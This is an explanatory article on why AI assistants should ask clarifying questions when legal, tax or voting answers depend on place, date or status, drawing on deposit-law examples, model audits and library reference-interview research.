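# Teaching AI assistants to ask clarifying questions when the answer depends on jurisdiction

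## How a correct answer depends on place, date and status

Many questions about law, tax, benefits and public services have different correct answers for different people. Countries and states make different rules, legislatures amend them, and a single rule often treats groups of people differently. People who ask an AI assistant (a chat program such as ChatGPT or Claude) these questions often leave out the facts that determine which answer applies to them. The assistant can then guess, or it can ask the user a clarifying question to get the missing fact. Librarians have studied when and how to ask such questions since the 1960s, but most of the work on getting language models to ask them dates from 2025 and 2026.

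A tenant might ask an AI assistant, "How large a deposit can my landlord ask for?" and give no other details. The deposit is money the landlord holds against unpaid rent or damage.

### One question in four places

In California, a landlord can now usually charge a security deposit of up to one month's rent, on top of the first month's rent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 12* (2023) set that cap, which took effect on July 1, 2024. An October 2025 amendment to the same section of the Civil Code concerns how landlords return deposits, and the summary in CalMatters' *AB 414* (2025) describes the one-month limit as existing law.

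New York also caps deposits at one month's rent, under a different statute with different exceptions. The New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units* exempts registered seasonal homes, owner-occupied cooperative apartments, homes under the older rent-control laws, and several kinds of retirement and care housing. Rent-stabilized apartments, where the law limits rent increases, fall under a separate section, and the Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of rent stabilized dwelling units* also sets a one-month cap.

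Texas has no statewide cap on security deposits. The 2026 text of section 92.102 of its Property Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Security Deposit*, only defines the term. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2901*, a state House bill, would have added a one-month limit to that section, but the 2026 text doesn't include it. City ordinances may still limit deposits, according to the legal information site FindLaw, so "no limit" is correct for state law but may be wrong for a particular address.

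In England, the *Tenant Fees Act 2019* lets a landlord take a deposit of up to five weeks' rent where the annual rent is below £50,000, and up to six weeks' rent where it is £50,000 or more. A schedule to the Act defines a week's rent as the annual rent divided by 52, so five weeks' rent is somewhat more than a calendar month's. The UK government's guidance for tenants, *Tenant Fees Act 2019*, published in April 2026, gives the same figures, except that it states the six-week limit only for rents between £50,000 and £100,000. That difference affects few tenants. A more common mistake would be to give the English limit as the answer for the whole UK. The Deposit Protection Service's *The Tenant Fees Act and tenancy deposit cap* points out that Wales has its own legislation, which did not include a cap.

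### Date and status

Before July 2024, a California landlord could generally take two months' rent as a deposit for an unfurnished home and three for a furnished one. The new cap does not apply to deposits collected or demanded before July 1, 2024. Suppose a tenant moved into a furnished flat in May 2024, paid three months' rent as a deposit, and asks in December 2026 whether that was legal. The old rule applies, so the answer is probably yes. An assistant that applied the current cap would get this wrong, even if it had looked up that cap correctly.

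An assistant that asks about the date also needs to specify which event it means. In California, the relevant date is when the landlord collected or demanded the money. In England, it is the date of the agreement. The rules there apply to tenancies signed or renewed on or after June 1, 2019, according to the government's overview page, *Tenant Fees Act* (2019).

California's cap also has an exception for small landlords, who may take two months' rent. To qualify, the landlord must be a natural person, or a limited liability company whose members are all natural persons, and must own no more than two residential rental properties with no more than four homes for rent between them. The exception doesn't apply if the prospective tenant is a service member, and the limit is then one month's rent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis, *AB 414*, lists both provisions as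 current law.

Short official summaries can omit a condition like this. The San Francisco Rent Board's *Security Deposit laws are changing on July 1, 2024* and Los Angeles County's *Security Deposits* both explain the small-landlord exception but don't mention service members. An assistant that worked from either page would have no reason to ask about military service. The San Francisco notice also predates the change and introduces the old caps with "Currently", so a person or machine reading that sentence on its own could think the old caps still apply.

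The largest lawful deposit for a home that rents for 2,000 a month, in dollars or pounds, varies as shown below.

| Place and date of the deposit | Other facts | Largest deposit |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | Large corporate landlord | $2,000 |
| California, 2026 | Landlord is a person who owns one rental house | $4,000 |
| California, 2026 | Same landlord, tenant is a service member | $2,000 |
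| California, May 2024 | Furnished home, tenant is not a service member | $6,000 |
| New York, 2026 | Ordinary year-round rental | $2,000 |
| Texas, 2026 | None | No statewide limit |
| England, 2026 | New tenancy | £2,307.69 |

California and New York both generally cap security deposits at one month's rent, so an assistant that mistakes a Californian for a New Yorker will usually still give the right limit. But if the tenant then asks how soon the landlord must return the deposit, the same mistake would produce a wrong answer, because New York allows 14 days and California 21. Kuzma argues in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* that checking only the conclusion of a legal answer ignores what made it valid, such as its sources, the procedure and the period in which the rule was in force. Many different legal arguments end in the same conclusion, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that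 the assistant applied the right law.

### The terms

The jurisdiction is the country, state, province or city whose rules govern the user's case. The applicable date is the date whose rules govern the case, which may differ from the date of the question, as it did for the May 2024 tenant. Status is a legal or personal category that changes which rule applies, such as tenant, employee, minor or visa holder. The relevant status may be someone else's. Here it is partly the landlord's, and a tenant may not know how many properties the landlord owns.

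A material fact is a fact about the user's case that changes the correct answer. A fact is material if two values of it both fit what the user has said but lead to different correct answers. Many of the material facts that users leave out, though not all, concern place, date or status. For example, whether the home is furnished is material for a deposit taken in California in May 2024, and the annual rent is material for a deposit in England.

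An underspecified question leaves out at least one material fact, meaning one that could change the answer. Length is a poor guide to whether a question is underspecified. "What is the most a landlord can take today as a deposit on a rent-stabilized apartment in Queens?" omits who the landlord and tenant are and whether the apartment is furnished, but it has a single answer because none of those facts changes the cap there. A tenant could write three paragraphs about a quarrel with a landlord and still leave the question underspecified by never naming the state.

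An assistant therefore can't rely on one fixed list of facts for every deposit question. The size of the landlord's holdings matters in California but doesn't affect the ordinary cap in New York. Whether a rental was furnished mattered in California only until the end of June 2024. An assistant often needs to know the jurisdiction before it can tell which other facts matter, and identifying those facts is a separate problem.

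### Ambiguous words and disputed rules

Some questions are unclear because a word in them has more than one meaning. An English tenant who asks about "the deposit" may mean the tenancy deposit, which is limited to five or six weeks' rent, or the holding deposit, which reserves a property while the landlord makes checks and cannot exceed one week's rent. The assistant could know the address, the rent and the date and still give the wrong figure, so it needs to ask which deposit the tenant means.

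California and Texas also define "security deposit" differently. California counts cleaning fees and key deposits toward its cap if the landlord charges them at the start of a tenancy. Texas excludes rental application deposits and advance rent from its definition.

Clarifying questions don't help when the rule itself is disputed. For example, a tenant's landlord might be the sole member of two limited liability companies that each own two rental houses. The wording of the statute leaves room to argue either that the small-landlord exception applies to each company separately or that all four houses count against the person behind both. The tenant could supply every fact about the companies without settling which reading is correct. More questions would wrongly suggest that the tenant has the answer, so a useful reply explains the disagreement and what each reading would mean for the tenant.

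Developers who treat all these cases as "ambiguity" may train an assistant to ask whenever it is uncertain, even when the user has no information that would help.

### Overlapping rules and the place that governs

A rented home in Los Angeles County is subject to rules from several levels of government. The state caps the security deposit. In the county's unincorporated areas (those outside any city), landlords of homes fully covered by the county's rent stabilization ordinance may not increase the deposit during the tenancy, whatever its size. State law does not require landlords to pay interest on deposits, but some local rent-control laws do. The county directs residents who are unsure of their jurisdiction to a map searchable by address, which suggests that "I live in LA" may not be enough to determine which rules apply.

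A stricter local rule sometimes replaces the state's. The California Department of Justice's *Know Your Rights as a California Tenant* describes a statewide cap on rent increases that does not apply to homes already under a more restrictive one. The state cap also varies by area and year. In the San Francisco area, it was 8.8% for increases that began between August 2024 and July 2025, and 6.3% for those that began in the following twelve months. In San Diego County, it rose from 8.6% to 8.8% over the same periods. The assistant may therefore need to know the user's county, and perhaps their city, to answer a question about a rent increase, whereas the state was usually enough for the basic deposit cap.

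The relevant level of government also depends on the subject. *Start with State or Federal or Both?* (Ross, 2018), a handout for librarians, sorts US legal topics by where to look first. It lists landlord and tenant law under state law, bankruptcy and immigration under federal law, and employment, consumer and education law under both. For topics under both, Ross advises librarians to consider mentioning state and federal resources from the start, unless the reference interview (the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a user needs) rules one out. An assistant that asked every American user for their state would waste the user's time on some federal questions.

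Even when the level of government is clear, the law that applies may not be that of the user's location. New York's deposit statute applies to dwelling units in the state, so it caps the deposit for a student in Houston who is about to rent an apartment in Brooklyn. An assistant that relied on the location of the student's phone would apply Texas law by mistake. Similarly, the answer to a question about wages may depend on where the employee works, and the answer to one about income tax on where the taxpayer is resident. Some models infer a country from the language of the question, which is even weaker evidence than the user's location. "Where are you?" is therefore often the wrong question, and in the deposit example the assistant should ask "Where is the home?" instead.

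### How developers train a language model

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous collection of writing and repeatedly adjust its parameters, a very large set of values, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Such collections can easily contain repealed law alongside current law. For example, the Los Angeles Times' 1999 article *What Renters Should Know About Deposits* and UC Merced's undated help page *Security Deposits* both give California's limits as two and three months' rent. Predicting the next token does not by itself teach a model which of two conflicting pages gives the current law.

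Developers usually then train the model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of continuing text, and then on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers can use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies higher if people would probably prefer them, and then adjust the assistant towards high-scoring replies. Other methods learn directly from the pairs, without a reward model. Both approaches lead the assistant to produce more of what the raters favoured. A rater who compares "One month's rent" with "Which state is the home in?" has to judge the question without seeing the answer it would have led to.

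In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, each reply or conversation receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a program that compares the reply with a known correct answer, or from a reward model, so preference training often uses reinforcement learning too. Developers can wait until a conversation ends to give the reward, so that a clarifying question is rewarded if it leads to a better answer two turns later. This requires someone to play the tenant in thousands of practice conversations. Developers often use a simulated user, which is a second language model given a set of hidden facts, such as a furnished flat in Fresno and a deposit paid in May 2024, and instructed to answer as that tenant would.

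## What assistants do when the place is missing

When a question doesn't name a place, an assistant can ask where the case is, describe the rule in general terms, or give a conditional answer, which sets out the rule for each of several possible cases. It can also pick one place and answer for that. If it picks one, a scope statement, which gives the place, date and status the answer covers, at least lets the user notice a mismatch. Without a scope statement, the assistant has made a silent assumption, and a tenant in Cardiff may read a correct account of English law and never find out that it doesn't apply in Wales.

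### Which country models assume

The most direct evidence comes from *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, in which Wang and Suresh (2026) of Brown University gave seven language models 60 prompts about taxes, work, healthcare, pensions and other public matters. Each prompt was a short noun phrase, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", that named no country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher produced matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese. American companies developed four of the models (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and Chinese companies the other three (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

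The researchers gave every model every prompt under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message). They used no system prompt in the first, told the model in the second that it was a helpful assistant and should answer "directly and concisely", and told it in the third to give "only one answer". This produced 2,520 responses. One bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model wrote each response, labelled them by hand with the country whose rules they mainly used, or as covering several countries or none in particular.

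Wang and Suresh report these results separately for American and Chinese models. The table below combines all seven.

| Language and system prompt | US only | China only | Another single place | Several places | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none added | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, helpful | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
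| Chinese, none added | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, helpful | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

With no added prompt, about a quarter of the models' English responses covered only the United States. Most of the other English responses compared several countries or stayed general. Chinese responses were much more likely to cover a single country, and about half covered only China.

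The instruction to give one answer more than tripled the share of US-only responses to English prompts, to 74.5%, but barely changed the share of China-only responses to Chinese prompts, which rose from 51.0% to 53.3%. Among the Chinese-developed models, that share fell from 61.7% to 46.1% as more responses became general. Asking only for a direct and concise answer did not have the same effect. A developer who tells an assistant to give one clear answer, perhaps because users complain about long answers, may therefore remove the comparisons that would have warned some users that the rule varies.

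The pattern was in the same direction for all seven models under all three conditions, but its size varied. Across the three conditions combined, Gemini 3 Flash gave US-only responses to 53.9% of English prompts and GPT-5.4 to 25.0%.

The audit can't establish the cause. Wang and Suresh suggest that English web text about institutions mostly concerns American ones and Chinese text mostly concerns those of mainland China, so a model learns to assume the corresponding country in each language. Feedback from American raters during training could add to this. But the companies that serve the models may also insert their own instructions, and a translated phrase never matches the original exactly. Whatever the cause, someone in California who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese has a fair chance of getting China's rules.

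These percentages don't estimate how often real users get the wrong country's law. "Tax filing and payment procedures" reads like the heading of an encyclopedia article, and a comparison of several countries is a sensible response to it. Someone who asks "When do I have to file?" wants a date, so a model may commit to one country more often. But real questions often contain clues, such as a currency or the name of a form, that could lead the model to the right country.

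Relying on one annotator is a smaller problem. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 125. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Occasional disagreements like these would not produce gaps as large as those between the two languages.

The labels are a more serious limit for studying clarifying questions because they record only the country. A response that opened with "In the United States" and one that described American rules without naming the country would both count as US-only, so the 23.6% combines responses that state their scope with responses that leave it unstated. The labels also don't mark clarifying questions, so a response that gave the American rule and then asked where the user lived would still count as US-only.

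### What models do instead of pointing out the gap

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models tell users that something is missing in *LexPilot*, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) built from Chinese civil judgments. They ran two smaller studies before building it.

In the first, 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read about real cases for two minutes each. The researchers then took the material away and asked them to write to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Each of the 50 cases had two points in dispute, and legal experts had identified the facts needed to decide them. Students without legal training included 68.1% of these facts and left out at least one in 176 of their 400 messages. Law students included 86.6% and left out at least one in 83 of their 400. The students probably forgot some facts that they would have remembered about a dispute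 of their own. But both groups had the same two minutes, so the difference between them suggests that people also leave facts out because they don't know which ones matter.

The second study gave the incomplete messages to three models. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the replies into four types.

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the information was inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
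| General advice that discussed the possible cases | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| General advice that ignored the missing facts | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

One message came from a farmer who had taken a neighbour's sheep after her flock ate his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbour carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he asked whether he could sue for their value. Kimi-K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely sue her" and explained how to file the case. It didn't ask about the document's terms, although he might have signed the cornstalks over to her in it.

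The figure of 4.2% to 7.3% somewhat understates how well the models did, because it counts only replies that said the facts were inadequate. Advice that covers the possible cases can serve a user just as well, and sometimes better. Counting both kinds of reply, GPT-5.4 addressed the missing facts in 39.0% of its replies, GLM-5 in 40.5% and Kimi-K2.5 in 31.6%. The remaining replies, about 60% to 68% depending on the model, gave the user no sign that a missing fact could change the answer.

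These figures depend on DeepSeek-R1's sorting. Legal experts later agreed with 92.7% of its decisions on the main benchmark, but that check didn't cover these four types. The missing facts were details such as who paid for a house or who hired a worker, and never the country, because every case was Chinese. The study is therefore good evidence that models answer incomplete legal questions without comment, but only indirect evidence of what they do when the place is missing.

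### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might answer the farmer because it doesn't notice that the place is missing, or it might be able to notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

The researchers took 1,000 general-knowledge questions from an existing dataset, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Their categories of ambiguity include unspecified time and region. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain. Ten models first answered the questions, and a separate model checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question. In another task, the researchers asked the same ten models only whether each question was ambiguous.

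| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4.1 identified three quarters of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but it asked the user to clarify almost none of them. No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9%. Most models asked less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. This could matter for assistants that search the web before they answer, because a clear official page about California deposits makes a tenant's question look answerable even if the tenant never mentioned California.

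The two failures need different remedies. If a model can't detect that a deposit question depends on the state, instructing it to ask when something is missing will do little, and the developer has to improve its ability to detect missing facts. If the model detects the gap but answers anyway, the developer could add a step in which it examines the question before answering, or change what training rewards. Su and Cardie favour changing the rewards. They suspect that models learn not to express uncertainty because human raters prefer direct answers.

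As the middle column of the table shows, GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked a clarifying question whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for roughly 434 of the ambiguous questions and 220 of the clear ones, so about a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. The models have some ability to recognise ambiguity that they don't use, though "knowing" overstates it. An assistant that simply acted on these judgements would ask too many questions.

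Other reasons for caution are that all ten models are old and that the answering task asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. A person who wants a television air date also has less reason to welcome a clarifying question than a person who wants to know whether to sue.

LexPilot's main benchmark tests newer models on 432 cases, each in a complete and an incomplete version. The prompt told models to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and otherwise to ask for what was missing, one question at a time. Zhang and colleagues scored how well the models told the two versions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.5. Even with the instruction to ask, the models did not reliably recognize when they needed to. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.72, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.71 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.70.

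When the researchers required the models to ask questions, even the best performer, Claude Opus 5, failed to produce a single relevant, answerable question within two rounds in about a quarter of the incomplete cases.

Asking usually improved the final answer. The researchers scored each model's predictions against the court's actual verdicts, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 when it predicted from the incomplete version, 0.518 after questioning a simulated user, and 0.646 when it had the complete version from the start. Eight of the ten models improved when they could ask, though the average gain was only 0.041.

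In a further test with dialogues prepared in advance, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after questions that brought out the disputed facts and 0.386 after questions that missed them. The second score is lower than its score with no questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. The prepared dialogues also differed in other ways, so the irrelevant questions may not fully explain the lower scores. Still, it would be unwise to count every clarifying question as an improvement, here or in similar tests such as InsufficiencyBench, another 2026 benchmark of incomplete legal questions.

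### Reported cases of the wrong place's rules

In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, describes a business owner who was convinced that a tax planning technique would work. The owner showed the firm the prompt and the AI tool's response, which was clearly about American tax rules. The strategy would not have applied to a Canadian resident and could have caused filing problems. Lewis says that models don't always recognise the difference "unless the user is very precise", which suggests that the prompt hadn't mentioned Canada.

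This is one person's account, in an article based on a survey by Dext, a company that sells AI bookkeeping software. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are Businesses Losing Money by Using ChatGPT-Style Tax and Financial Advice?* reports that half of the 500 accountants and bookkeepers surveyed knew of businesses that had lost money because of incorrect AI advice. The article with the personal account states instead that half of businesses have lost money this way. The survey covered bad AI advice of every kind, so it doesn't show how common the wrong-country error is.

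For employment law, Wang and Suresh cite a guide in which Yerty warns that general chatbots bring the wrong country's law into British workplace disputes. Older and firmer evidence comes from law lecturers at The Open University, who asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard six questions typical of those the university's free law clinic receives, covering family, employment, consumer and housing law. The first answers often relied on American law, frequently without saying so. According to Stuff's (2024) version of the lecturers' article, all the chatbots said that giving legal advice was not their function and recommended professional help. That general warning does not replace a scope statement, because it does not tell an English reader that the law described is American.

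The same error seems likely within one country on questions about US voting rules, since states set their own deadlines and procedures. But the error is hard to identify from the answer alone. Fortune (2024) reported a test in which four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019. The chatbots may have applied another state's rule, or Nevada's rule from before 2019.

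The 2026 tests found many errors but don't attribute any of them to another state's law. In October, seven chatbots gave outdated or inaccurate answers to 13.9% of questions about voting logistics, according to a study covered by NPR and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings.

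The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, ran a larger test in June 2026, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The institute asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, questions about ten states and set each query's location to the relevant state. Even with the location set, 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter might need.

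Many of the errors came from outdated rules. Five of the six models gave an old Arizona deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a ballot, five business days after the election, when the 2026 rule was five calendar days. Asking which state the voter lived in would not have prevented this error. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers also varied by state, from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out.

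States United's *AI and Elections* found better results for questions that named the state. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's contained a factual error. In early 2026 the researchers found none in 402 responses. The second round covered fewer states, and partway through it Google began returning lists of links with no text, which reduced the chance of error. The improvement is encouraging, but it applies to users who have already named their state.

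One question in that study did lack a material fact. It asked for the closest polling location in a named state but didn't give the voter's address. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88.2% of its responses to this question, compared with 33.6% for the others. States United attributes this to the platforms having no other choice. A model can't name the closest polling place without an address, but it can write a complete and plausible answer about deposits or income tax without knowing the state or country.

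## What research on library reference desks found about asking

Reference librarians, who help library users find information, also get underspecified questions, but they train to ask for the missing details. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured whether asking helps librarians answer correctly more often.

### How a need becomes a question

The standard account is Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), a report that became a journal article in 1968. Taylor taped 60- to 90-minute interviews with librarians and information specialists, most of whom worked for companies and research organisations such as Bell Laboratories and RAND. Their users were often engineers and scientists with a definite job to do.

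In Taylor's account, a need for information passes through four levels. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words. The conscious need is a still ambiguous and rambling description in the person's mind. The formalized need is a clear statement of the question. The compromised need is the question as the person presents it to the library, reshaped to fit what they expect the library to have.

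A tenant might feel uneasy when a landlord demands a $6,000 deposit, then wonder whether landlords are allowed to do this. The tenant's formalized question might be whether a landlord in California can take three months' rent as a deposit on a furnished flat. But the tenant asks the librarian for "something on deposit limits", because that sounds like the title of a leaflet. The tenant knew the state all along but left it out when asking. The librarian's job is to work back from this compromised need to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one. One library user asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to need research for a company proposal on commercial aviation.

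Taylor found five things that librarians try to establish:

- the limits of the subject
- why the person wants the information
- the person's background, such as their job and how much they already know
- how the request fits the way the library organises its files
- what kind of answer the person will accept

Taylor thought the second was probably the most critical, because people often can't define what they want but can explain why they need it. The fifth can be as simple as a deadline, since needing something within 30 minutes rules out most kinds of answer.

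Place isn't on the list, probably because these librarians mostly served colleagues in their own organisation, and a question about the properties of a metal has the same answer in every state. Taylor mentions law only briefly, saying that legal questions tend to be precise and their answers less precise. An assistant that used the five items as a checklist might ask a tenant why they wanted to know about deposits but never ask where the home was.

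The account is also based on what librarians said about their own work. Taylor had no measurements of whether these conversations produced better answers, and wrote that no quantitative data on the process existed.

### Open, closed and neutral questions

Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, collected definitions of question types to classify what librarians ask in online chats. An open question lets people answer in their own words, as in "How are you hoping to use this information?" A closed question limits them to choices the librarian supplies. One librarian asked, "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" to find out whether a user meant New Jersey's state legislature or its members of Congress.

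A closed question gets one fact quickly, but the librarian has to already know which fact is missing. An open question can bring out facts the librarian would not have thought to ask about, though the user may still leave out the important one.

Either kind of question can fail because of its wording. "Can you tell me more about what you are looking for?" invites a long reply, but a user can answer it with just "yes." In one chat, a librarian asked, "Can I ask what grade level this is for?" and the user replied, "Ok."

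Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, proposed a type of open question that gives the librarian more control. It comes from Dervin's theory that people look for information to make sense of a situation. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, explains that such a question is open in form but steers the user towards the situation they are in, the gap in what they know, or the use they will make of the answer. A librarian could ask the tenant, "What happened that made you want to check this?" (situation), "What are you unsure about?" (gap) or "What will you do once you know the limit?" (use). The tenant might answer the first by saying that a landlord in Fresno has just asked for three months' rent, which gives the librarian the place, the date and the amount at once.

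Neutral questions also avoid a problem with asking "why". In *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, Dewdney and Michell (1997) point out that librarians need to know people's reasons, but "Why do you want this information?" is ambiguous and can provoke unproductive or even hostile replies. A tenant could easily hear it as a demand to justify the request. Dewdney and Michell recommend asking neutral questions or giving enough context for the user to understand why the librarian is asking.

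A field experiment in three Ontario public libraries divided 24 librarians into three groups. One learned neutral questioning, one learned listening and questioning skills from counselling, and a control group had no training. The researchers recorded the librarians' conversations with 334 users before and after the training, and 236 users rated the service. Users rated the answers from librarians trained in neutral questioning as more helpful than those from either of the other groups. However, ratings were high from the start, and the control group's ratings fell from the first period to the second, which may account for some of the difference. The ratings also measured how helpful an answer seemed, so a user could rate an incorrect answer as very helpful.

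### The Maryland studies

The Maryland State Department of Education measured correctness directly in four surveys between 1983 and 1994, using more than 11,000 test questions in all. Dyson (1999) described the surveys at a conference of librarians in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*. In the first survey, people posing as ordinary users took the same 40 questions to 60 public library branches. They asked 20 in person and 20 by telephone, for a total of 2,400 tests. The staff did not know which questions were tests.

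Users got a correct answer about 55% of the time. In 918 of the tests (38.2%), the librarian gave both the correct answer and its source.

Other studies had found similar rates, and librarians began to speak of a "55 percent rule". Hubbertz later argued that the consistency came largely from how researchers chose their questions. They commonly dropped questions that almost everyone or almost no one answered correctly, which pushed the average towards the middle. A study of telephone reference in rural libraries used easier questions and found that 81% of answers were correct. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence about librarians in general, but it is still a useful baseline for comparing librarians who faced the same questions.

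Correct answers were associated with the librarian's behaviour, but not with the size of the collection, the number of staff, how busy the library was or how long the librarian spent on the question. *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department* (Arthur, 1990) lists the behaviours with the strongest links to correct answers: probing, paraphrasing the question, asking open questions, showing interest, seeming comfortable with the question, and following up at the end.

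Arthur adds that a few basic reference sources contained all the answers, so a librarian who understood the question had a good chance of finding the answer. This made the survey good at detecting the effect of understanding the question. Legal questions are often harder. In the 2026 election tests, chatbots gave outdated deadlines even when the researchers had set the user's state.

Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published the results of the first survey in 1985. Later researchers quote two comparisons from the 1985 article, but only one of these comparisons fits the overall result.

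The first concerns negotiating the question, which means working out with the user what they need. Librarians did this in 49% of encounters and then gave a correct answer 62% of the time, while those who did not negotiate "almost never" gave one. But 62% of 49% is only about 30% of all encounters. To reach 55% overall, the librarians who did not negotiate must have been right in about 48% of their encounters:

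(55 − 0.49 × 62) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48

"Almost never" may refer to a stricter standard of correctness or a narrower group of librarians. If "correct" means the same thing throughout, the difference was about 14 percentage points, which is worthwhile but much smaller than the quoted version suggests.

Librarians who asked the closing follow-up question, "Does this completely answer your question?", answered correctly 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Librarians asked it in only 12% of encounters. These figures do fit the overall rate, since 76% in 12% of encounters and 52% in the other 88% average to 54.9%.

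The question is still used, for example in the checklist of reference behaviours in the Ohio Library Council's *Module 3*. But it may not account for all of the 24-point difference, because librarians who think they have found the right answer may be more willing to ask it. It also depends on the user being able to recognise a wrong answer, and the tenant in Cardiff who reads about English law would probably say yes.

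Maryland then trained staff in the behaviours that the survey had linked to correct answers. More than 200 people from 14 library systems took a three-day workshop, where they practised on real users' questions and took turns as librarian, user and observer. Afterwards they coached one another at work, because the workshop's designers knew that people often stop using new skills once a course ends. In a second survey of the same 60 branches, trained staff answered more than 77% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for untrained staff.

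Dyson attributes the difference to the training. The result is stronger evidence than the first survey, which could only show that better librarians behaved differently. But Dyson describes a treatment group and a comparison group without mentioning random assignment, so the trained staff may have worked in libraries that were already better or more eager to improve. The workshop also taught several behaviours at once, including showing interest and following up, so the 17 points can't all be credited to clarifying questions.

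According to Dyson, staff gave wrong answers mainly because they lacked skill in these behaviours, or had the skill but did not use it consistently. The second reason resembles Su and Cardie's finding that language models could often identify an ambiguous question but rarely asked about it.

### What librarians ask in online chats

In an online chat, a librarian has only the user's typed words to go on, much as an AI assistant does. A team led by Radford and Connaway randomly sampled 850 chats that took place between July 2004 and October 2006 on QuestionPoint, a service shared by more than a thousand libraries. The team excluded 258 chats that gave no opportunity for clarification, for example because the connection failed, leaving 592. It published its full results in 2011.

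Librarians sought clarification in 436 of these chats (74%). They asked most often about the topic, in 196 chats. In 135 chats (31% of the 436), they asked for background, which included the user's location, school grade, career and any time limits. One librarian asked, "Are you in the NYC area?" The team did not count location separately, so it is unknown how many of the 135 chats included a question about it.

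Librarians asked about twice as many closed questions as open ones (569 against 285). They did more than half of their clarifying before searching. Users volunteered most of their details during the search, sometimes because they saw that the librarian was on the wrong track. A scope statement gives an AI assistant's user a similar chance to correct the assistant.

In 151 chats, users were also passing on a question from someone else, nearly always a teacher who had set an assignment. Taylor's librarians had a similar problem when a vice president sent a researcher to the library, because the researcher often didn't know why the vice president wanted the information. A user with a legal question may be asking about her mother's tenancy in another state, which is one more reason to ask where the home is.

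### Whether clarifying improved accuracy

The team also checked the answers to 134 factual questions and concluded that clarification "considerably improved accuracy". Its main comparison covers only the 98 correct answers. Librarians had clarified the question for 72 of these (73%) and had not done so for 21 (21%), while the other five needed no clarification. The percentages are therefore not the rates at which librarians were right with and without clarification.

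To tell whether clarification helped, we need to compare how often librarians were wrong with and without it. They clarified 96 of the 134 questions, and answered 72 of those correctly and 24 incorrectly. Of the other 38 questions, five needed no clarification. The librarians could have clarified the remaining 33 but didn't, and they answered 21 of those correctly.

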